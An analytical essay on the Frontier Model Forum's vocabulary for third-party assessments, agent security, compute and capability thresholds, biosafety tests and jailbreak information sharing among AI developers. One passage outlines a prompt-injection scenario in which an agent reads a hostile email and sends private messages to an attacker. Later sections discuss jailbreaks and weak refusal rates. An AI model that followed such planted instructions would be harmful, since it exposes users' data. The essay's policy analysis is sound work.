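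The Forum openly describes how each kind of check can fail. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts, which outsiders often struggle to get. A reviewer who reads only the test design will miss mistakes made while running the test, and one who reads safety documents learns how safeguards should work but not how they hold up under stress. The Forum also reports that training a model to behave well "often creates only shallow modifications", leaving harmful abilities accessible. That is an awkward admission for its members, but regulators should find it useful.

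A company can use the three functions to decide what help to buy. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while one near or past a threshold might also benefit from a robustness assessment. Regulators have more reason to read the definitions closely, because if a law required only "third-party assessment", a developer could argue that it had complied by hiring a biologist to help write its own test. That would be supplementation, which the Forum acknowledges is less about evaluating safety claims, so a regulator who wants an independent check should ask for confirmation or robustness by name.

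The Forum writes that an open-ended assessment, one of its robustness methods, can also involve "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams that did the original testing. Internal assessors can do good work, but most people would not call them a third party.

The developer decides nearly everything else, including whether to invite an outsider, whom to choose, when to start and how much access to give. The Forum advises it to provide only the minimum information necessary. The report explicitly leaves out assessments of regulatory compliance. It also doesn't compare its vocabulary with terms that engineers and auditors already use, such as "verification" and "validation". The Forum promised that comparison in a later publication, but its list of publications had no matching title by the end of July 2026.

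*Frontier AI auditing*, a report from outside the Forum, sets out a more demanding approach, with graded levels of assurance, deep access to non-public information and continuous monitoring. Its assurance levels would indicate how much confidence a check deserves, whereas the Forum's categories indicate only what kind of check an outsider performed. A two-day rerun of a few tests and a two-month rerun of all of them would both fall under the Forum's category of "replication".

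The Forum's best argument for going slowly is that few organizations can do deep audits well. If every developer suddenly had to pass one, many of the audits would be poor. But the shortage of capable auditors depends partly on the developers, who control access to the models and could pay for more testing. The Forum lists funding and access among the unsolved problems, and its members are best placed to solve them.

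### New terms for agents

The Forum also needed terms for AI agents. It wrote to CAISI about agents in March 2026, in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security*, and published a brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, in June. In the brief, the Forum accepts that "agent" has no settled definition and provisionally defines it as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user.

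The Forum then divides an agent into four layers: the model, the guardrails and design choices around it, the "harness" (software that manages memory, planning and tool use), and the tools themselves. It also separates deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. Blocking an agent's access to a folder is deterministic because it should work whatever the model does, while a classifier that looks for malicious instructions is probabilistic and will miss some.

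The brief shows how an idea enters the shared vocabulary. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison, who is outside the Forum, described a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three could read an email containing hidden instructions, collect private messages and send them to the attacker. In October 2025, Meta, a Forum member, published a "Rule of Two" for agents. Within a year of Willison's description, the Forum's brief used his phrase and cited Meta's rule for the proposal that no agent should have all three abilities at once. The Forum called the rule "one proposed mitigation" rather than a requirement, and told businesses that deploy agents to weigh security against usefulness.

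It also describes agent security as a "shared responsibility" among developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, third parties such as merchants and websites, and users. A company can use this list to tell customers which controls they must set themselves. A regulator could use the list to assign each group duties that match what that group controls.

Dividing responsibility this way is reasonable, since a developer cannot know which files a customer will open to an agent. But the companies that build the models helped write the list, which places some of the responsibility on others. The Forum correctly says that the potential damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted, but most users are in a poor position to judge which permissions are safe.

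The Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, cites the June brief when it distinguishes agents from the models underneath them, but its definition of agents seems narrower. It describes them as combining advanced reasoning with planning, memory, tool use and the ability to carry out complex workflows autonomously. A simple program that uses a model and one tool to book a meeting fits the June definition but probably not the July one. The difference hardly matters in a discussion paper, but it would matter in a law that copied either definition.

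### Dropping "safety" from the name

The Forum used to call its members' policies "frontier AI safety frameworks", and now calls them "frontier AI frameworks". The dated titles on the Forum's publications list place the change between late April and mid-June 2025:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Components of Safety Frameworks |
| 7 February 2025 | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks |
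| 22 April 2025 | Introducing the FMF's Technical Report Series on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks |
| 18 June 2025 | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks |
| 13 February 2026 | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks |

The Forum adopted the new name inconsistently. In April 2025, it used both the new name and "FAISF", an abbreviation of the old one, in the same text. The PDF of *Third-Party Assessments* has the series title "Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks", while the web version keeps "Safety" in that title. In its December 2025 annual report, the Forum applied the new name to older briefs, changing the February 2025 title to "Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks", but its publications list still has the original. The *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page has the new name in its heading and "safety frameworks" in parts of the text.

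The Forum does not appear to have explained the change. The new name fits the companies' own titles better, since only four of the twelve frameworks the Forum listed in April 2025 had "safety" in their names. Meta's was already called the "Frontier AI Framework". The change also makes the Forum's influence harder to trace, because anyone searching government documents for its wording has to look for both versions.

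### Harms outside the Forum's scope

An obvious objection is that this vocabulary covers only a few of the ways AI can hurt people. A company could follow *Components of Safety Frameworks* closely without mentioning a model that ranks job applicants unfairly, or workers who lose their jobs to AI agents. Some of these harms are already happening, while the Forum focuses mostly on catastrophes that may never occur.

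The Forum explained its choice briefly in August 2024, saying that it had started its workstreams on biology, cyberattacks and security "given their importance to public safety". It does not claim that discrimination or job losses are unimportant, and its earlier work touched on bias. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, warned that frontier AI could "exacerbate societal harms". The paper used bias to explain why evaluators sometimes need to measure absolute risk, because whether a system is biased at all can matter more than whether it is worse than the alternatives.

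The December 2024 taxonomy defines risk broadly to include negative effects on users, groups and societies, which would also cover discrimination. However, its detailed examples are about pathogens and other misuse.

A small organization has good reasons to specialize. Few people know how to test whether a model could help make a virus more dangerous, and the companies that build the models employ many of them. Rival companies can also cooperate more easily on such testing, since none of them wants its product to contribute to an attack. Discrimination and employment have their own laws, regulators and experts, and those regulators and experts don't need the Forum to define the problem for them.

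The Forum's reliance on consensus makes its narrow scope harder to defend. In *Components of Safety Frameworks*, it listed increasingly autonomous systems only as a possible addition to CBRN and cyber, and said there was no broad consensus yet. Its coverage has since widened. By April 2025, it had described tests for autonomous AI research and mentioned that some developers also test for deception. In July 2026, it discussed loss of control over agents that use biological tools. These are all severe risks of the kind its members already worried about.

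Harms from ordinary paid use are a harder subject for the same six companies. If a customer uses a model to screen job applicants or replace staff, the developer earns money from that use, so its interests conflict with those of the people affected much more directly than when a terrorist misuses the model. A process that waits for all the members to agree is likely to address those harms last, if at all.

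The narrow scope is therefore reasonable for the Forum but risky for anyone who borrows its terms. A legislator who takes "frontier AI framework" from the Forum may also adopt its list of risks and write an AI safety law that omits hiring.

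## How the Forum defines thresholds

The strongest safeguards in a frontier AI framework apply only once a model reaches a threshold, so how the company defines that threshold determines when they apply. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), the Forum classifies thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model, a capability threshold measures what the model can do, and a risk threshold measures how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

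### What each threshold measures

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, and so can tell before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which makes compute a rough proxy for danger. But better algorithms can give a small model dangerous abilities, and a large model may have only harmless ones. The Forum therefore recommends compute only as an initial filter. It cites Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, then base safeguards on the results of that scrutiny.

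Capability thresholds relate more directly to the harm. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer has to test for such an ability, and a weak test can miss it. A capability threshold also does not account for how a model is deployed. The same ability is less dangerous in a model that only vetted laboratories can use than in one that anyone can download.

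A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI, a government might set a hypothetical limit of less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. No developer could currently show that its model met such a limit, because AI lacks the long experience and well-understood failures that aircraft estimates are based on.

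Meta uses a variant that the Forum calls an outcome-based threshold. The company describes a disaster, works out how someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model would make that possible. It is difficult to come up with enough realistic scenarios.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. The Forum explains their use as a compromise, since they track danger better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk. This reasoning is technically sound, but capability thresholds also suit developers. A regulator can check a compute count with arithmetic, and a numerical risk limit would commit a company to a figure, but a capability threshold usually depends on a word like "significant", which leaves the company room to decide.

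### Counting the operations

Even the simplest threshold needs counting rules. The Forum proposed some in May 2024 in *Measuring Training Compute*, one of its earliest briefs, while saying that it would prefer thresholds based on capabilities once those had matured. The European Commission (2025) later published its own rules in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The annex includes a common approximation for large language models:

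C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

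Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the states' threshold. Small differences in counting don't matter with margins this wide, but they can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.

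| Counting choice | The Forum | European Commission | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts every operation equally | Same | Counting 8-bit operations as half would cut a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leaves it out | Same | Including it could add about a third and raise 8 × 10²⁴ to nearly 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating private synthetic training data | No rule | Counts it, including data the developer discards | Could add a lot for a model that learns mostly from such data |
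| Training a larger model that then teaches a smaller one | No rule | Leaves it out | The smaller model can stay under a line that its teacher crossed |
| Accuracy | Allows approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Allows an overall error of 30% | Under the Commission's rule, a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could really be 1.17 × 10²⁵ |

The first two rows match, as we would expect if the Commission had adopted the Forum's rules, but engineers could easily have reached both rules independently. The Commission went further than the Forum on synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

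A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran and their speed. The Forum's version uses each chip's peak speed, while the Commission's also multiplies by the share of that peak the chips achieved. If Meta's chips had averaged 38% of their peak, the Forum's version would put the 405-billion-parameter model at 10²⁶, the American threshold. The Forum suggests the hardware method for initial assessments, where overestimating is safer than underestimating.

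The formula becomes less reliable as models depart from the simple design it is based on. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the start-up Reflection AI describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters that uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. Its first phase of training, called pre-training, covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations with all the parameters and 3.3 × 10²⁴ with the active ones, and these figures fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate, because the Forum and the Commission both want developers to count the operations actually performed.

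That still leaves out Beam's later training. Reflection AI ran about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks more than 100 million times and learned from the results. To push the total past 10²⁵, each chip would have needed to average roughly 260 trillion operations per second, assuming they all ran throughout. The Commission's annex gives a peak of 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100, and Reflection used a newer, faster chip. Chips often run far below their peak when a model is generating text, so Beam could plausibly be above or below the threshold. The Commission generally counts everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would seem to include those attempts. The Forum's 2024 brief doesn't mention them.

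When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research group Epoch AI. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, on training small models with the outputs of large ones, and on reasoning training after pre-training, so a count that covers only pre-training can miss a good deal of what makes a model capable.

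The Forum also recommended limiting what developers report. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the one it judges best, every six months. This would save a lot of repetitive testing. But the best variant overall may not be the best at biology, so a variant with unusual skill in a dangerous field could go unreported unless the developer chose to mention it.

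### From a capability to an acceptable risk

In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, the Forum describes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. A model crosses the "enabling capability threshold" when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The company then applies an "acceptable development or deployment threshold" to decide whether its safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further, so a model that crosses the first threshold can still be released.

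Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difference. Both are versions of one model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The underlying abilities are the same, so a capability threshold alone could not explain why Anthropic treats the two releases differently.

For the second decision, a company can compare the risk with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023, or measure how much its model adds to everything now available. The Forum warns that measuring against current tools allows "risk creep". Suppose a company strengthens its safeguards whenever a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by at least five percentage points over existing tools. Five models in a row could each add four points without triggering stronger safeguards, though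 together they would add twenty. With a fixed baseline, the second model would trigger them because the total increase would have reached eight points.

With a fixed baseline, a developer may hold back a model and protect nobody, because a rival has already released an equally capable one without safeguards. The members' frameworks, as the Forum described them in June 2025, handle this differently. OpenAI could relax its requirements after a rival's release, but only if it confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before adding safeguards. It could also reconsider the safeguards it required if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, though it would remain more cautious than that developer and push for regulation. Google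 said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others did the same.

These exceptions are understandable, but they mean that one reckless developer, possibly outside the Forum, could lead several careful ones to loosen their safeguards. A body that brings competitors together is well suited to solving this problem, because each company could hold to a fixed baseline more easily if it knew the others would too. The Forum called for "harmonized practices" but left the problem unresolved.

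### The biosafety threshold

The Forum came closest to a common threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published in May 2025. The paper compares the frameworks of the Forum's six members and finds slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the core threshold if it could give people with little scientific training significant help in acquiring, making or using a biological threat, beyond what they could manage with other resources.

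No single test settles whether a model has reached it. The Forum recommends that developers combine several evaluations and judge the evidence as a whole. It lists five abilities that would be strong indicators if a model were significantly better at them than existing resources:

- reasoning about biological threats at an expert level
- helping someone acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design, including solving problems with laboratory procedures
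- helping with the release of a biological weapon
- carrying out biological research autonomously

Benchmarks can show what a model knows, expert red-teaming can show how well it reasons, and uplift studies can show whether it helps non-experts in practice. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough. Its brief sets no passing or failing score for any of these methods, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

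If a model reaches the threshold, the developer considers more assessment or safeguards, which is a fairly mild consequence. The Forum reasons that information alone may not be enough for an attack, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. This is a fair point about the risk, but it also means that the consensus covers when to assess a model further and not when to stop.

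The brief includes each member's own threshold as of May 2025, which makes it possible to test the claimed consensus. Anthropic and OpenAI are a good pair because they seem so similar:

| | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | OpenAI, "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with a basic background in science or engineering | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| Comparison | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |
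| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats |
| Activity | Obtaining, producing or deploying them | Creating them |
| Amount of help | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Time and money | Up to a year, with funding | Not specified |

The two companies are clearly worried about the same kind of person, but neither threshold is stricter in every case. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT and Anthropic's comes after it, so a model could look like a large improvement on the tools of 2021 but a smaller one on those of 2023. OpenAI's threshold would then be stricter. But Anthropic's is broader in other ways, since it covers help with obtaining or deploying a weapon as well as making one.

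Microsoft's framework shows a larger disagreement. It assigned its top level, "Critical", to a model that greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI put help for novices one level lower, at "High", and reserved "Critical" for more extreme abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The members agreed that helping non-experts matters, but not on how severe a risk level to assign it.

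The Forum acknowledges that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are ambiguous, that developers have to use their own judgment, and that this makes comparisons between companies harder. It suggests that agreeing on what counts as significant may be useful. Such an agreement would matter more than the one the brief reports, because any company can accept a threshold if it gets to define the key word itself.

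### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the main pieces of evidence developers use for this kind of decision. It is a set of laboratory questions made by SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the AI Safety Fund helped pay for it.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains the design. Many biology tests for AI resemble exams, but laboratory work often depends on practical knowledge that people learn from colleagues. SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of almost six years' experience, and 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on problems they had met in their work. Each question describes an experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could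 answer by searching the web. The final set has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio left out some material it considered too hazardous.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. In the first published results, in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before the Forum published its biosafety threshold.

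Scores have risen since then. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks results on the test, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. SecureBio (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and measured 52.0%. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from that summer, reports a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship.

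These scores are strong evidence that models can give expert advice on laboratory problems, but weaker evidence that a model has crossed the Forum's threshold, which concerns what people with little expertise can do. A beginner may not know enough to describe a failed experiment or follow the advice. SecureBio concedes part of this objection but points out that manuals, tutorials and AI models can help a beginner reach the stage where these problems arise, and that the test covers the places where people without experienced guidance are most likely to get stuck. It also says that the test does not measure hazard directly, because it covers standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes.

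The human baseline also needs careful interpretation. Experts scored only 22.1% in their own fields, which seems oddly low. Each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. In practice, researchers also ask each other for help. In March 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to measure how groups of experts perform, which would be a fairer comparison for a model trained on the work of thousands of people. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%.

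The virology test has still stayed useful longer than most. A test can't help a company tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one if every model passes it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk, but named the virology test as an exception at the time.

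An uplift study tests more directly whether a model meets the threshold. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (June 2025), the Forum announced that it was funding one with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Novices would try to complete a multi-step laboratory procedure, with or without a leading AI model. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. That precaution is reasonable, but it could keep the most relevant evidence about the threshold from the public.

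### What the cyber report changed

The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) applies the same approach to cyberattacks. One of its two core thresholds, which closely resembles the one for biology, is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is whether an AI system can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

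This second threshold is new because it doesn't depend on how much a human gains. A company can put the system in a practice network and see whether it breaks in, without comparing two groups of people. The result is easier to interpret than that of an uplift study, but the Forum notes that practice networks often have no defenders, so a system that succeeds in one might fail against a company that is watching for intruders.

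The report also suggests using a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. This would save developers from repeating every test on a model that is much like the last one. But it would bring back the risk of creep if developers kept replacing the reference model with their latest release. An older, fixed reference model would avoid that.

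The Forum also says companies must weigh the benefits to defenders. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or the owner fix it. Biology has dual uses as well, but in cybersecurity the same discovery can serve both sides within hours. Restricting a capable model might therefore leave some systems less safe.

The frameworks agree less on the details of cyber thresholds than on those of biological ones. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, while the Forum's core threshold refers to a beginner. Meta includes large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold, but it gives no numbers. Most of the frameworks also contain little about highly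 skilled attackers such as state hacking groups, even though the Forum acknowledges that they may be able to do the most damage.

The members don't share a central test either. Of the nine benchmarks the Forum lists them as citing for cyber, seven are cited by only one member each and the other two by three each. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well a model fixes ordinary software problems, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could attack a network.

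Testing one model at a time may also miss some dangers. In its July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools, the Forum warned that combining the two may create capabilities that are hard to see when a developer evaluates either one alone. A general model and a specialized biology program could each stay below a threshold they would cross together, and a different company might be responsible for each.

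### Who decides whether a model has crossed

The most serious objection to all these thresholds is that the developer both sets them and judges whether its own product has crossed them. Vague thresholds make this worse, because outsiders can't accuse a developer of crossing a threshold if they can't tell where it is.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High" in both biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity. It then judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" and released them. The classification is to the company's credit, since a developer that only wanted to avoid trouble could have argued that the models fell short of "High". But the release depended on the judgment about safeguards, which OpenAI also made itself.

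SecureBio tested those safeguards after the models' limited first release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse more than 90%. The result shows that "sufficiently" was a judgment on which informed people could disagree, and no outsider had the power to overrule it. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, because a refusal rate doesn't measure risk and OpenAI may have improved the safeguards before the wider release in July.

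Developers can reply that only they have the data. They hold the unreleased models, including versions without safeguards, and know how they trained them. Some results are also too dangerous to publish. An outside body without this knowledge might set thresholds that nobody could measure, or that missed the abilities that matter.

The reply is partly right, but developers can share this data when they choose to. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for a week before its release, with the filters for biological content switched off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided a version without trained refusals, and SecureBio kept control of its own methods. So an outsider can measure a model's most dangerous abilities before the public gets it. OpenAI still decided who got access and for how long, and evaluators have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports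 that SecureBio receives grants from the Forum and licenses its tests to several leading AI companies.

Developers' access to the data is a better reason to let them measure a capability than to let them decide how much of it is acceptable. The Forum wrote in June 2025 that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits requires "inclusive public discourse" and input from many groups. It did not propose a way to get that input, and its members continued to set their own thresholds.

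Compute thresholds already work differently, because legislators choose the number and developers count the operations. Governments could divide the work the same way for capability thresholds if they had their own tests. The European Commission is moving in that direction. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will spend three years building biological evaluations for the Commission, and plans to integrate the Virology Capabilities Test into the assessment framework. The Commission would then be using a test that AI companies helped pay for, but it could run the test itself and decide what score is concerning.

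## How members share information and grade jailbreaks

When a company finds a way around its own model's safeguards, the same method may work on its rivals' models, so they have reason to want to know about it. In March 2025, all six members of the Forum signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about such problems. The agreement covers most of what members share privately, so outsiders know much more about its rules than about what it has achieved.

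### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum had already tried something less formal. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement turned this into a standing arrangement for three kinds of information:

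- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or normal operation. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. A member might share who the attackers seem to be, how they got in, or the technical traces they left.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

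A member that discovers a jailbreak, such as one that gets its model to help with a cyberattack, is not obliged to share it. If it does, a confidential system built by the Forum passes the finding to the teams at other members that work on that kind of problem. Those teams may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. For example, they could add the jailbreak to their tests or train their safeguards to block it. The Forum has not said how quickly members usually share a finding, or whether every member receives every report.

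Governments and independent researchers are not part of the arrangement. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes its original mandate as a mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government", but in May 2026 the Forum was still only exploring information sharing with governments. It plans to bring in other frontier AI companies first. A member can brief an agency on its own, so officials may learn a good deal, but each company chooses what to tell them.

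The Forum reported on the first year in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might write. The Forum said that the shared information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gave no figures. An outsider can't tell how many reports the six companies exchanged, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum could publish a yearly count without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

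### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement. The Forum's six members compete with each other. A member's report about a dangerous capability could reveal what its unreleased model can do and roughly when it will be ready. A discussion of safeguards could lead to an agreement among all six to delay a product.

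Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. However, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. Such information is usually technical and very different from prices or production plans. Jailbreak reports resemble cyber threat reports fairly closely, unlike reports on a rival's most advanced capabilities.

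The Forum's main protection is the agreement's narrow scope. Before the signing, the Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what members could share and what legal protections they needed. Members can use the shared information only for the nine permitted uses. For example, a company that learns a rival's model has become much better at finding software flaws can use this to design a safety test, but not to plan a competing product.

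This restriction is sensible but hard to enforce, because an engineer can't forget what a rival's model can do. Some of the permitted uses are also broad, such as "advancing AI safety research" and informing safety-related model development, and both kinds of work often make models more useful as well. The Forum has not described how it would detect misuse or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

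Antitrust law may also limit what the Forum can achieve. A joint promise to keep to strict thresholds is legally riskier than sharing facts about jailbreaks, because it could mean that members hold back products together. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance, which might let the members do more, though Congress would have to trust them not to use it to limit competition.

### Deciding what to publish

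Companies must also decide how much to tell the public about their own tests. A detailed report on a biological test helps other researchers check the result, but it might also point an attacker toward a promising method. Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Forum suggested three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*:

| Tier | Who receives the information | What it usually includes |
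|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless examples, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | Those responsible for reducing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

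Test results can change the tier. A developer would normally name the model it tested, unless the test exposed a dangerous weakness that was still unfixed. The developer could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum recorded one disagreement in a footnote. Testers often enhance a model before measuring it, for instance by giving it extra tools or training, and many experts thought developers should publish how they do this. A model can look harmless only because testers made little effort to bring out its abilities. The experts did not reach a consensus, so the Forum put the details in the middle tier. As a compromise, it suggested publishing a rough measure of the effort, such as the number of hours spent.

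Some experts also wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, its developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. There are good reasons for this, but it means the public would learn less about more worrying models.

The tiers also restrict information for both safety and commercial reasons. The Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one reason to keep training data private, and puts proprietary tests in the middle tier alongside hazardous ones. When a public report omits a detail, readers can't tell whether the company withheld it for safety or commercial reasons.

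Companies agreed on tiers, but their reports still differed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a published reporting standard called STREAM to compare spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out. If one company could safely publish a certain kind of detail, the others probably could have too.

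### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum separated three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who | Companies, researchers and governments, in any direction | Usually a company to an authority | The affected company, with outside help if needed |
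| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |

A single problem could involve all three. If a company noticed an attacker using its model to break into a hospital network, its security team would cut off the attacker's access, which is incident response. If the law defined this as a reportable incident, the company would notify the authority. It might also share the attacker's methods with other developers so that they could look for the same activity.

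The distinction is useful because the three activities need different rules. Companies will share less if every early warning they exchange could lead to a penalty, and a law that requires reports does not give an agency enough staff to act on them. The Forum therefore wants authorities to define incidents precisely, consult the companies that will have to report them, and allow time for proper analysis. It also wants authorities to ensure that sharing information does not accidentally trigger a duty to report it. These recommendations are reasonable, although each would also make things easier for the Forum's members.

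Governments receive nothing through the Forum's own voluntary sharing channel, yet the Forum argues that voluntary sharing is generally better than mandatory reporting for minor incidents and early warnings. If legislators followed this advice without creating another way for governments to get this information, officials would still hear about a disaster but might never hear about the near misses before it.

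The Forum points to aviation as an industry that has dealt with similar problems, and aviation has a good answer to this one. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details and publishes reports. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system and generally waives certain penalties for pilots who use it. The Forum's channel is similarly confidential but produces no comparable public record.

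The Forum presented the same distinctions at a NIST workshop on 14 May, two days after publishing the brief. In its slides, it said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A mandatory reporting system would therefore need a separate body to run it.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

A dispute over one jailbreak soon showed how little companies and officials agreed on which jailbreaks are serious. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days before. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes the department's action to an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks that worked only for a narrow set of tasks.

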